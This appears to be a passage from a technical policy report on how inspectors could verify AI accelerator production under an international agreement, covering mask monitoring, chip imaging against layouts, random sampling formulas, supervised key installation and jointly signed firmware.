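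Some machines can write directly on a wafer with an electron beam, without a mask. They are too slow for mass production. If the beam took as long to draw one layer of a large die as the mask writers in the 2018 survey took to draw a mask, one layer of an 80-die wafer would take four weeks. But changing one square millimetre on each die would take only about 45 seconds a die, or an hour a wafer. At that speed, one machine could alter a layer on the 830 wafers needed for 10,000 accelerators in about five weeks. The real speed could be quite different, but these machines leave a serious gap in any scheme that monitors only masks. The cameras that track wafers would have to cover these machines too.

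Finally, masks determine only what the fab prints. Manufacturers also install keys and firmware, and often burn tiny fuses in the finished chip to turn functions on or off. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often includes an option to disable secure boot. Two accelerators made with the same masks could therefore leave the factory with different security settings.

### Making companies vouch for a design

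The United States already makes foundries and packaging companies partly responsible for knowing what they produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule targets the kind of diversion that brought TSMC's chips to Huawei.

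Under the rule, a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process counts as a controlled data-centre chip unless the exporter can show otherwise in one of three ways.

| Who vouches for the chip | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| The designer | The US government has approved the designer, or the designer is based in an eligible place and gives the foundry information to pass on |
| The foundry, if it also packages the chip outside China and other restricted places | The foundry attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
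| An approved packaging company | The packaging company makes the same attestation |

The limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The original lists named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. For designers that are eligible but not yet approved, the foundry must report every quarter which chips it sold and how many.

The rule was still in force in 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

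The bureau chose simple measurements because foundries may not know what a design does. Their contracts can forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from the file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, however, says leading chipmakers have significant visibility into the designs they print. Both can be true, since a foundry may have the layout but lack the right or the expertise to interpret it. A treaty could override the contracts. Mask inspectors would also have an easier task, because they would only need to compare each mask with a registered file, not judge the chip's performance.

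The bureau's method of counting transistors would work well at SMIC. It multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At N+3's density, a 140-square-millimetre phone chip counts as about 16 billion transistors, and two 400-square-millimetre dies together count as about 91 billion. A package would reach the 30-billion-transistor limit at about 265 square millimetres of N+3 silicon. Because the limit applies to the finished package, a company cannot avoid it by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies.

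The precedent's main weakness is that the US rule relies on companies with reasons to be careful. TSMC could lose access to American technology if it ignored the rule, and it gains little by protecting a dishonest customer. SMIC and Huawei are under the same government, which might itself want to cheat. CSIS also questions whether the bureau has the capacity to enforce the US rule.

An agreement could still borrow the requirement for signed statements, provided inspectors could check them. SMIC would declare how many wafers it had printed from each registered mask set, and the packaging plant would declare how many dies of that design it had received, including rejects. The number of dies received would have to equal the number of wafers printed times the number of dies per wafer, minus any dies on wafers that inspectors had seen destroyed.

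## How could inspectors tell that finished chips match the agreed design?

Inspectors can use masks to tell which layout a fab printed, but the layout itself could contain a backdoor, and a finished chip could differ from its layout. They would have to check both that the agreed design does what its designers claim and that the manufactured chips match it. Most research on tampered hardware covers only the second check. Baker and colleagues note that researchers in this field often assume that the factory is dishonest but the designer is honest. American inspectors examining an Ascend chip would have as much reason to suspect Huawei, which designs it, as SMIC, which makes it.

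### Is the agreed design sound?

Design software turns the engineers' code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then turns the netlist into the layout. Someone could insert a backdoor at any point, so inspectors who had read the code would still have to show that the layout matched it.

Design teams have tools that check each version of the design against the previous one, and inspectors could run those tools on their own computers. Baker and colleagues also consider repeating the whole conversion from code to layout. But the software does not always give the same result twice, and converting a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Inspectors could instead work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as companies already do in intellectual property disputes.

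All of this requires the designer to disclose the design, at least to a computer system that keeps the files confidential. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might lose less by this than they fear, because large parts of the leading AI chip designs have reportedly already been stolen. This argument is weak, because a company that has lost a design to one rival still has reason to hide it from the others.

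If the security features used published designs, companies would have less to disclose. OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust that Shavit pointed to in 2023, was still in development at the time. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) that, after seven years of work, OpenTitan was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. Nuvoton makes the chip. lowRISC, which manages the project, expected Google to start using it in data centres later that year.

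Publishing a design lets outsiders attack it to find weaknesses, but does not by itself make it secure. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked OpenTitan before it went into use, working with the design teams on both trial and production chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the tests led to several hardening measures, some of which will benefit future versions of the chip. Under an agreement, experts whom every party trusts would need to run similar tests before the masks were made.

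Caliptra is closer to what an AI accelerator needs, because it is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes Caliptra, asks chipmakers in its specification to adopt the code and firmware unmodified. But the specification doesn't cover how they turn the code into silicon, so two chips with identical Caliptra code can have different layouts. Inspectors would have a known design to start from, but would still have to examine each chipmaker's version.

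Inspectors would also have to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy. It might sign every message correctly even though the main processor starts up without using it.

Ordinary testing cannot rule out a backdoor in the design. If the circuit misbehaves only when it receives one specific 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Formal verification avoids this problem. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as "the secret key never leaves this block", and a computer checks a proof that it holds for every possible input. The proof covers only the properties the engineers thought to state, and only that version of the design.

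Formal verification takes a lot of skilled work, so it suits small designs. An accelerator is far too complex to prove correct as a whole, but a root of trust might be small enough. The same applies to software, where Baker and colleagues contrast Linux, which has millions of lines of code, with programs of tens of thousands of lines that isolate one workload from another. In 2025 they expected AI to make formal verification cheaper and more widely applicable. AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, which makes that expectation more plausible. Both sides would still have to agree on what to prove.

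### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct way to check a finished chip is to take it apart. A technician removes the package, then grinds or etches away the material covering the circuits. A scanning electron microscope takes thousands of overlapping pictures, and software joins them and compares the result with the agreed layout. To see every layer, the technician has to photograph and remove them one at a time, which destroys the chip.

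In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tested how well this works in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using four chips that Moos had designed earlier. They could not add tampering to chips that already existed, so Moos instead altered the design files until each differed from its chip in ten places. The rest of the team had to find the differences without knowing where they were. In some places the chip had a logic cell (a small standard circuit) where the file showed only filler, and in others it had a different cell from the one in the file.

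| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

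The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The researchers expected that a clean room, a microscope built for imaging chips and better software would improve the results.

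*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same pictures with better software, which found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. Most types of cell were easy to tell apart, though the 28 nm chip was again the hardest. The study also found that some changes do not show up in pictures of this kind at all, though other imaging techniques might reveal some of them. It recommends that designers test a fab's library of standard cells in advance and use only the cells that inspectors can identify reliably. An agreement could require this for the security features.

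The trial was easier than a treaty inspection in two ways. Moos chose the changes at random, whereas a government would choose the ones it thought inspectors were most likely to miss. The team also compared only the bottom layer, where the cells are. A full inspection would have to include the wiring above them.

### From 28 nm to an AI accelerator

Even the 28 nm chip was about four generations behind a 7 nm-class accelerator, counting the 20, 16/14 and 10 nm processes in between. SMIC's N+3 process fits several times as many transistors per square millimetre as a typical 28 nm process. No published trial has compared a complete accelerator with its layout.

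The size of AI chips is also a problem. The team needed 36 hours of microscope time to image just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one layer of the 665-square-millimetre die in Huawei's 910B would take about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years on one microscope. The 910B's finer features would also need sharper images. If each pixel had to be half as wide, the microscope would have to record four times as many pixels, and one layer could take more than 11 years. If false alarms were as frequent per square millimetre as on the 28 nm chip, inspectors would have to check about 250,000 of them for each die.

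To speed this up, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors take many copies of the chip, strip each one to a different layer and photograph them all at once. Inspectors could also use microscopes with many beams. With 100 microscopes as fast as the one in the trial, one layer of the large die would take about ten days. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a full comparison would need either many more microscopes or much faster ones.

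Analyzing the images is easier to automate. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes neural networks that identify metal lines and the connections between layers in electron microscope images with fewer errors than older methods. Inspectors could also count the arithmetic circuits in the images to find out whether a designer had understated a chip's performance.

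Comparing one chip completely with the agreed design would be useful even if it took months. All chips printed from the same masks should have the same layout, so a change to those masks would show up in any chip the inspectors opened. However, examining a single chip would not reveal whether the fab had changed only a few lots.

### Cheaper tests that leave the chip working

Electrical tests are fast enough that manufacturers already run them on every chip. They send in signals, check the outputs and test the connections. These tests find faulty chips but offer very little protection against deliberate changes, because a competent attacker would make sure the chip still gave the right outputs.

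A chip's power consumption reveals more, because it varies with what the circuits are doing. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, recorded 2,000 power measurements from a small microcontroller while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on most of these normal measurements, then tested it on another 2,000 recorded after they tampered with the firmware. The network flagged 93.2 per cent of the measurements from the tampered firmware at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and 97.1 per cent at a 5 per cent rate.

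The team then tested each kind of tampering separately. At the 1 per cent setting, the method detected all the measurements with a hidden routine that ran during encryption, and almost all of those with an added delay. It detected only 53 per cent of the measurements in which the tampered firmware changed one bit of the output. It missed a hidden command every time, because the test never used that command.

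These results are far from showing that inspectors could screen accelerators. All the measurements came from one microcontroller in one session, so the network never had to distinguish tampering from ordinary differences between chips. The tampering was in the firmware, and altered silicon might produce a weaker signal. An accelerator also draws far more power than a microcontroller, which could easily hide the activity of a small security block.

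If power screening worked as well on accelerators, inspectors could open far fewer chips to find an altered one. Suppose 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 are altered. The screen would flag about 93 of them, along with 99 unaltered ones. About half of the flagged chips would therefore be altered, compared with 1% of chips picked at random.

Inspectors would need measurements from chips they knew to be good. Thummala and colleagues knew theirs were good because they wrote the normal firmware themselves. Inspectors at a foreign fab could instead measure the power use of a few chips, then take those chips apart. If the chips matched the layout, their measurements could serve as the standard for the rest.

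X-rays can image the inside of a chip without stripping it layer by layer, but today they are either too coarse or too slow. In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. They used a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very intense X-rays. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip. A 910B die could be cut into more than 30 million samples of that size.

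The institute has also imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres with a technique that does not require an isolated sample. *BeST* (2026) reports a synchrotron scan of part of a 40 nm microcontroller. Each point in the scan was 8.8 nanometres wide, but the researchers had to thin the chip first. Speed remains the main obstacle. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) says such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

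Imaging machines that fit in an ordinary laboratory are improving quickly but are still slow. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged a region of a 130 nm chip, about 25 by 10 micrometres, in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector. They estimate that less than two hours would have produced comparable images. At two hours a region, one square millimetre would still take 11 months, and the resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is too coarse for the finest features of a 7 nm-class chip. The team also thinned the sample from both sides, so the chip would not have worked afterwards.

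For now, inspectors could X-ray the package, for example to count the dies and memory stacks or look for an extra component. Checking the circuits still means destroying the chip, so inspectors can do that only for a sample.

### How many chips to open

If N is the number of chips, M the number that are altered and p the chance of catching at least one, the required sample is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

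where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the chance that n draws all miss the altered chips, (1 − M/N)ⁿ, which inspectors want to be no more than 1 − p.

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, inspectors need to check a random sample of 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up). The total output hardly affects this number as long as it is much larger than the sample.

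| Share of chips altered | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Epoch AI estimates output of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If 10,000 of those were altered, inspectors using the formula would need to sample 345 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only 1,000 were altered, they would need to sample about 3,450.

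These numbers assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they open it. In the 2023 trial, the team missed half of the replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. If the test recognises an altered chip only half the time, the sample needed when 1 per cent of chips are altered rises from 230 to 460. A larger sample does not help if the host has found a change that the test never detects.

The formula also assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection, so inspectors must draw the sample themselves from the whole output. A host that chose the chips would hand over unaltered ones, and a host that could exempt a category could hide altered chips in it. For example, if the host exempted 15,000 "engineering samples" and put all 10,000 altered chips among them, inspectors could open every other chip in the country without finding an altered one.

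Taking chips from only a few batches, or lots, would also weaken the test. In the earlier example, a wafer yields 20 accelerators, so a lot of 25 wafers yields 500. The 1.5 million chips would come from 3,000 lots, and 10,000 altered chips could all come from 20 of them. If inspectors took their 345 chips from five lots, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of including an altered lot.

In a sound procedure, the host would first list the serial numbers of all finished chips, including rejects it meant to sell and chips for the armed forces. After receiving the list, inspectors would draw numbers at random, using a method that neither side could predict or control. They would collect the selected chips at once and keep them sealed until they reached the laboratory. If the host said that a chip had broken or already shipped, it would have to produce the remains or help inspectors find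 the chip, so that it could not use false excuses to keep chips from being tested.

### A chip that matches can still be insecure

If inspectors find no differences, they have shown that the fab built the agreed design, but someone may still find a way to break that design. Baker and colleagues think this is likely for current AI chips and the next generation.

Security features on other chips have been broken before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module certified to a high security level. Attackers have also got around secure boot on products from Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the roots of trust and related protections made by Intel and AMD. Some products have become more secure. Public methods for breaking into iPhones, for example, now work only on phones with software several years out of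 date.

Baker and colleagues also criticise how companies design AI chips. The security experts they interviewed often recommended a separate part of the chip used only for security, but Nvidia's accelerators use a processor that also handles other tasks. Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They also have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security.

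An international agreement adds problems that better engineering would not solve. The inspecting party may distrust both the designer and the fab, and a chip's owner can attack it for years in a private data centre. Flaws in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough.

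The evidence supports their caution, but it comes mostly from products that companies designed to meet commercial deadlines. OpenTitan shows that a group of companies can publish a root of trust, have outsiders attack it and still bring it to market. But it has not yet been in use for long, and attackers have much less reason to target a Chromebook than a data centre that a government wants to hide.

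### Checking only the security block

Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the parts that matter for security, which would make sampling far more practical. Suppose, for illustration, that the root of trust and its connections occupy one square millimetre. At the speed of the 28 nm trial, one microscope would take about 13,000 hours, or a year and a half, to image one layer of that area on 345 chips. Imaging one layer of the entire die on each chip would take it about 980 years if the dies were large.

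The host would have to put the security features in one place and tell inspectors where they were. Existing accelerators may not be built this way, so the rule would probably apply only to new designs. Inspectors would also have to read the permanent start-up code directly from the memory cells that hold it, because tampered code could falsely report that it was genuine.

The weakness of this approach is that a circuit outside the security block could start the main processor without the block's permission, or read the key as it passed along a wire. To reduce this risk, inspectors could compare one or two complete chips of each design with the layout, however long it took, and check only the security block on several hundred others. Mask records would help to show that the fab had not changed the remaining circuits in between. The block would also have to hold a secret key that nobody had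 copied, and microscope pictures cannot prove that.

### Putting the trust in a separate device

Baker and colleagues also consider leaving the AI chip unmodified and monitoring it with a separate device. One version is the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a secure processor that sits beside the chip and monitors the data passing in and out. It could record random samples of that data and check them against what the owner said the chip was doing. Simpler devices could measure power use or temperature.

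A monitoring device's main advantage is that it can be slower than an AI chip. Both sides could agree on a simple, open design, use the same device in every country, watch it being made and take a random sample apart. They could add some versions to accelerators already in use, and replace the devices if someone found a flaw. At least the parts that hold keys and sign reports could probably be made with an older process, and the 2023 trial found every change at 40 nm and above.

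Capturing the data would be much harder. An accelerator exchanges terabytes a second with its memory and neighbouring chips, and the memory sits in the same package, where there is little room for a tap. Connections between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and easier to reach. Recording everything at that speed would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device could keep only samples. The device would also miss whatever happened inside the server.

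No one has yet worked out how to confirm from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the declared program. The owner might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or send data by a route the network tap did not cover. Baker and colleagues therefore pair network taps with cameras, physical barriers and enclosures that reveal tampering.

If separate monitoring devices worked, fab inspectors could worry less about the security features on each chip. They would still have to count the chips, because a device can monitor only an accelerator it is attached to.

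## How could inspectors supervise the installation of keys in new chips?

A chip straight from the production line has no private key, so a remote inspector cannot distinguish the chip's report from one that somebody wrote on a laptop. Attestation and licensing can begin only when the chip holds a private key that nobody else has and the inspecting party knows the matching public key.

Key injection is the manufacturing step that places or generates this key in the chip and certifies the public half. The certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip. Anyone who could issue certificates freely could pass off a laptop as an accelerator, so inspectors would have to prevent unauthorized certificates as well as keep the private keys secret.

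### When to install the key

Manufacturers usually install root keys at wafer test or when they give the finished device its identity, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in cars. Wafer test and the final test after packaging suit key installation because a machine already powers each die or chip separately and exchanges signals with it.

Inspectors could supervise key installation at wafer test, so that every working die had an identity before it left the fab. But some dies would then fail during packaging, and inspectors would have to cancel their certificates. If inspectors supervised installation at final test instead, they could see the complete accelerator and fewer chips would fail afterwards, but good dies without keys would already have travelled from one plant to another.

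OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a two-stage procedure. At wafer test, the tester gives each die a number and can lock the die for transport. The keys and certificate are installed after packaging. The same split would suit an AI agreement, because the number would tie each die to its position on the wafer-test map. Inspectors could then match the dies that reached the packaging plant with those that left the fab. A two-die accelerator would have two numbers, and its certificate should list both.

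Supervised key installation should be able to keep up with chip production. Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, or one every 21 seconds, day and night. A station with ten sockets could therefore spend three and a half minutes on each chip.

### Making and certifying the key

The steps below combine OpenTitan's procedure with the one in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

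1. The tester finishes the electrical tests and takes the chip out of test mode. Until then, OpenTitan's hardware blocks the installation of root secrets.
2. The chip generates a random number, called a seed, or receives one from a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores keys and signs with them.
3. The chip stores the seed in fuses, tiny elements that an electric current changes permanently. Caliptra's seed is 512 bits long. The chip calculates its private and public keys from it.
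4. The chip sends out its public key with a request for a certificate. An HSM checks the request and signs the certificate.
5. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes most test and debugging functions. Caliptra records each state in fuses, so the chip cannot return to an earlier one.
6. The manufacturer adds the chip's number and certificate to a register.

A chip can also derive its seed from a physical unclonable function (PUF) instead of storing it in fuses, where someone with a microscope could read it. A PUF is a circuit that measures tiny random differences left by manufacturing. For example, a memory cell tends to settle at the same value, 1 or 0, each time it powers up, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs from chip to chip. The readings vary a little with temperature and age, so the chip also stores data for correcting errors.

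These methods differ in who could learn the key.

| Where the key comes from | Who could learn it during manufacture | What inspectors would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An HSM generates it and sends it to the chip | Whoever controls the HSM, and anyone who can decrypt the message | The HSM and the people guarding it |
| The chip generates it and stores it in fuses | The designer, if the random numbers are predictable; anyone who can read the fuses through a test mode | The random number generator and the locks on the test modes |
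| The chip derives it from a PUF | The designer, if the circuit has a hidden output; anyone who can measure it through a test mode | The PUF circuit and the locks on the test modes |

Commercial versions of these methods protect a chip's designer from a dishonest factory. NXP's *User Guide* describes a smart card that lets customers install secrets at factories they do not trust. OpenTitan likewise does not trust the foundry or the test house with secrets, but it assumes that the two will not collude to defeat the check that a chip is genuine. That assumption would fail under an AI agreement, because SMIC, the packaging plant and Huawei are all under one government. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that arise when the designer is also a suspect.

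Sending in a key from an HSM is particularly risky in that situation. In the procedure described in Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE provisioning*, for example, the chip decrypts the delivered secrets with a key built into its circuit. This keeps the secrets from factory staff, but the company that designed the circuit could know the built-in key.

It would be better for the chip to generate its own key, since neither side would then need to handle it. The main weakness is the random number generator. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) calls for a hardware source with high entropy, meaning one whose output is very hard to predict. A dishonest designer could build a generator that only looked random. If it had just 40 bits of real randomness, there would be about a trillion possible keys, and the designer could try them all until one matched the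 chip's public key. A possible precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened it.

To reduce this risk, each side could send the chip a random number, which the chip would mix with the one it generated. A party that could predict two of the three numbers would still not know the key. The inspectors' number would have to travel over a cable the inspectors controlled, because the host could otherwise read it. The mixing would happen inside the chip, so inspectors would still rely on comparing sample chips with the agreed design.

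### A station that neither side controls

The two sides could install keys together in a locked room at the packaging plant. Each would bring its own hardware security module (HSM), of a model the other side had already examined, and a certificate would be valid only if both HSMs signed it. This would prevent the host from secretly certifying extra chips, and the inspecting party from inventing a certificate for a nonexistent chip and then accusing the host of hiding it.

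The parties could instead split one signing key between the two HSMs so that both had to take part in every signature. This would make certificates shorter, but the software would be more complicated and both sides would have to trust it, so two ordinary signatures seem better.

Both HSMs would need a way to check that each request came from the chip in the socket. Otherwise the host could generate keys on a server, have them certified and use them to imitate chips. OpenTitan and Caliptra guard against this with a tag on each request, which the chip calculates using a secret it shares with the HSM. But a host that designed the chip might also know the secret, so inspectors would have to control the wiring between the socket and the HSMs. They could also occasionally cut the chip's power to confirm that it stopped responding.

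A recent prototype shows why it isn't enough for a chip to generate its own key. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) describes a device for aircraft electronics that creates a signing key in a part of the chip the main processor cannot read. Searches of the accessible memory found no trace of the secret, but a remote party has no evidence that the device's key came from a trustworthy configuration. The inspectors' signature at a supervised station would supply that evidence.

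Aarne and Petrie propose similar oversight for the separate security processors they would attach to AI chips. One person from each major bloc would be on site at all times, and someone other than the manufacturer would test each processor. Each processor would go to a randomly chosen test site. If an AI agreement had three stations for installing keys and assigned chips to them at random, a host that had corrupted one station could not choose which chips went there.

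They also suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices, which would be about 1,500 chips a year at Epoch AI's forecast of Ascend output. Inspectors could repeat the certificate check on some of these with their own equipment, in case the host had tampered with the station.

The greatest practical weakness is that either side could stop production by withdrawing its hardware security module (HSM). At Votkinsk, a dispute over one scanner held up a missile for eight days. A similar dispute at a key station could hold up thousands of chips a day. The parties would need spare HSMs on site and a sealed store for chips held up during a dispute. They would also have to agree in advance how long an inspector could withhold a signature without giving a reason.

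### Matching certificates with dies and chips

The station would give inspectors an exact count to compare with the wafer and die accounts. The table continues the earlier example of a line that makes 120,000 good large dies a month. It uses invented losses and assumes that every package holds two dies and one certified key, and that the stores start empty.

| Stage | Number in the month | Evidence |
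|---|---|---|
| Good dies from wafer test | 120,000 dies | Wafer-test maps and the count of rejects |
| Dies lost in packaging | 2,000 dies | Inspectors see the remains destroyed |
| Packages reaching the key station | 59,000 packages | Die numbers read at the socket |
| Packages that fail before they get a key | 900 packages | Inspectors see them destroyed |
| Certificates issued | 58,100 certificates | Counters in both HSMs |
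| Certified chips that fail later | 100 chips | Inspectors see them destroyed and cancel the certificates |
| Certified chips still in the store | 500 chips | Count of the sealed store |
| Chips shipped | 57,500 chips | Shipping records and checks at the gate |

Every figure should follow from the others. Subtracting the 2,000 lost dies from the 120,000 good ones leaves 118,000, which make 59,000 packages at two dies each. The 58,100 certificates should equal the total of shipped, stored and failed chips. If only 58,000 packages reached the station, 2,000 dies would be missing, and inspectors could use the die numbers to trace the missing dies to their wafers.

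Consecutive numbers on the certificates would make gaps easy to spot. Caliptra also has a fuse field for identifying the HSM used in manufacture, so an inspector who later found an odd chip in a data centre could trace it to a station.

The certificate count is more precise than any estimate based on yield, but it covers only chips that reach the station. A host that under-reported its good dies could package the surplus elsewhere without creating a discrepancy in the station's records.

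### Chips that bypass the station

Some dies will leave the fab without keys for ordinary reasons, such as packaging at another plant. OpenTitan's transport lock helps because nobody can use the die until they enter an unlocking code. Inspectors and the host could each hold half of each die's code. A die that failed its tests could go into a "scrap" state, which in OpenTitan shuts down everything except a port for reading the state. But this would disable an accelerator's arithmetic circuits only if they depended on the root of trust, so inspectors should still watch failed dies being destroyed.

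Two chips could share an identity if someone extracted a key from a finished chip, as Scher and Thiergart warn, or copied one from an HSM. The station could reject any public key it had seen before. With properly random 512-bit seeds, an accidental match is so unlikely that a repeated key would be strong evidence of a fault or fraud. But the station could not detect a copy installed elsewhere after the original chip had left. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching such a copy if the register also recorded a physical feature of each chip, such as its PUF readings or a microscope image of its surface.

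Manufacturers also keep ways to reopen chips so their engineers can find out why returned ones failed. In Caliptra, the factory stores up to eight public keys, and whoever holds the matching private keys can unlock debugging functions on a chip in use. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* is stricter and rejects temporary debugging access on production chips as too dangerous. The company that created an OpenTitan chip can still open it permanently with a code unique to that chip. This changes the keys the chip calculates, so the chip no longer matches its certificate.

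An agreement should require that last property. It could also require OpenTitan's most restrictive production state, from which nobody can reopen the chip, although manufacturers would then learn less from failures. If a design kept keys for debugging, each side should hold part of every key.

The hardest case is a host state that runs chips with no certificate. For clusters that mix compliant chips with others, Baker and colleagues suggest that the compliant chips check the certificates of the chips they work with. This would make it harder to add unregistered chips to a declared cluster, but it would not help against a secret cluster made entirely of unregistered chips.

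### Chips that will not run without a certificate

A certificate would matter much more if the agreed design did not compute without one. A good die that somebody recorded as scrap would then be of little use to a secret project. The host would have to defeat the chip's certificate check as well as hide the die, perhaps by printing a version of the design without the check. Inspectors could look for that version by monitoring the masks and comparing chips with the layout. The parties could also enforce a production cap at the station by programming both HSMs to stop at the agreed number.

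A die has to run in test mode at wafer test, before it has a certificate, so a stolen die left in that mode might still compute. Designers could limit the damage by having test mode disable the high-speed links to other chips, since a large training run needs thousands of chips working together.

The parties would also have to choose between activating each chip once, at the factory, and requiring it to keep renewing a licence. Renewable licences would let them respond to a violation discovered years later. But many governments want domestic chips so that no foreign power can switch them off. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. One-time activation would be easier for a host state to accept, and it would be enough for an agreement mainly about how many chips exist.

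### Who can sign firmware

A chip with a secret key and a valid certificate can still send false reports if its firmware is designed to produce them. The designer normally signs firmware, so Huawei could sign a version for its own chips that leaves out the agreed functions. Shavit noted in 2023 that a chipmaker and a state might collude in this way.

Shared signing is the obvious remedy, and Caliptra offers a working model. The CHIPS Alliance explains that Caliptra's specification provides for two firmware signatures of equal weight, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner. Under an agreement, the two signers could be the designer and the inspecting party. The inspecting party would have to read the firmware before signing it, and the host would want assurance that no update contained a way to spy on its data or switch off its chips.

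Disagreements would be most serious when someone had found a security flaw. The designer might want to send out a repair within hours, while the inspecting party needed weeks to study it. Aarne and Petrie favour consensus among designated approvers, with supermajorities as an alternative, and would give each update a limited lifetime to keep everyone up to date. That would give a great deal of power to a side that refused to approve the next update. For chips that run power grids or hospitals as well as AI research, letting the last approved version keep running would be safer.

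Old firmware can also be a problem because its signature remains valid. Caliptra has fuses that record a minimum version number, so a chip won't load anything older. It also has a fuse that turns this protection off, according to the CHIPS Alliance's published list of fuses. Inspectors would have to check at the station that nobody had set that fuse.

If someone stole a signing key, the parties would need to revoke it. Caliptra can hold 16 sets of manufacturer's keys and has fuses for revoking them. Baker and colleagues regard revocation as necessary when the designer is untrusted, because it prevents a stolen key from creating a permanent weakness. But each chip has to receive the revocation instruction, and one in a closed data centre might not receive it for months. Both sides should have to approve a revocation, since either could otherwise disable the other's updates.

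Cancelling a single chip's certificate is much simpler. The parties change an entry in the register, and nothing has to happen on the chip unless its design requires a valid certificate.

### Signatures that will last

All these arrangements would fail if someone found a way to calculate private keys from public ones. They could then sign firmware and issue certificates without access to the station. The register would still expose an invented chip, which would have no entry, but not an impostor using a real chip's private key. A root of trust can't switch to a new signature scheme as ordinary software can, because it checks its first signatures with start-up code fixed in the silicon. The designer therefore has to choose schemes that will stay secure for the chip's lifetime.

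In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

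Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies had backed the US government's call for a faster move to the NIST standards. None of this shows that elliptic-curve signatures, an older type that both OpenTitan and Caliptra use, are among the weak ones. But a designer finalizing a chip's start-up code now cannot rule that out, and would be unwise to rely on these signatures alone.

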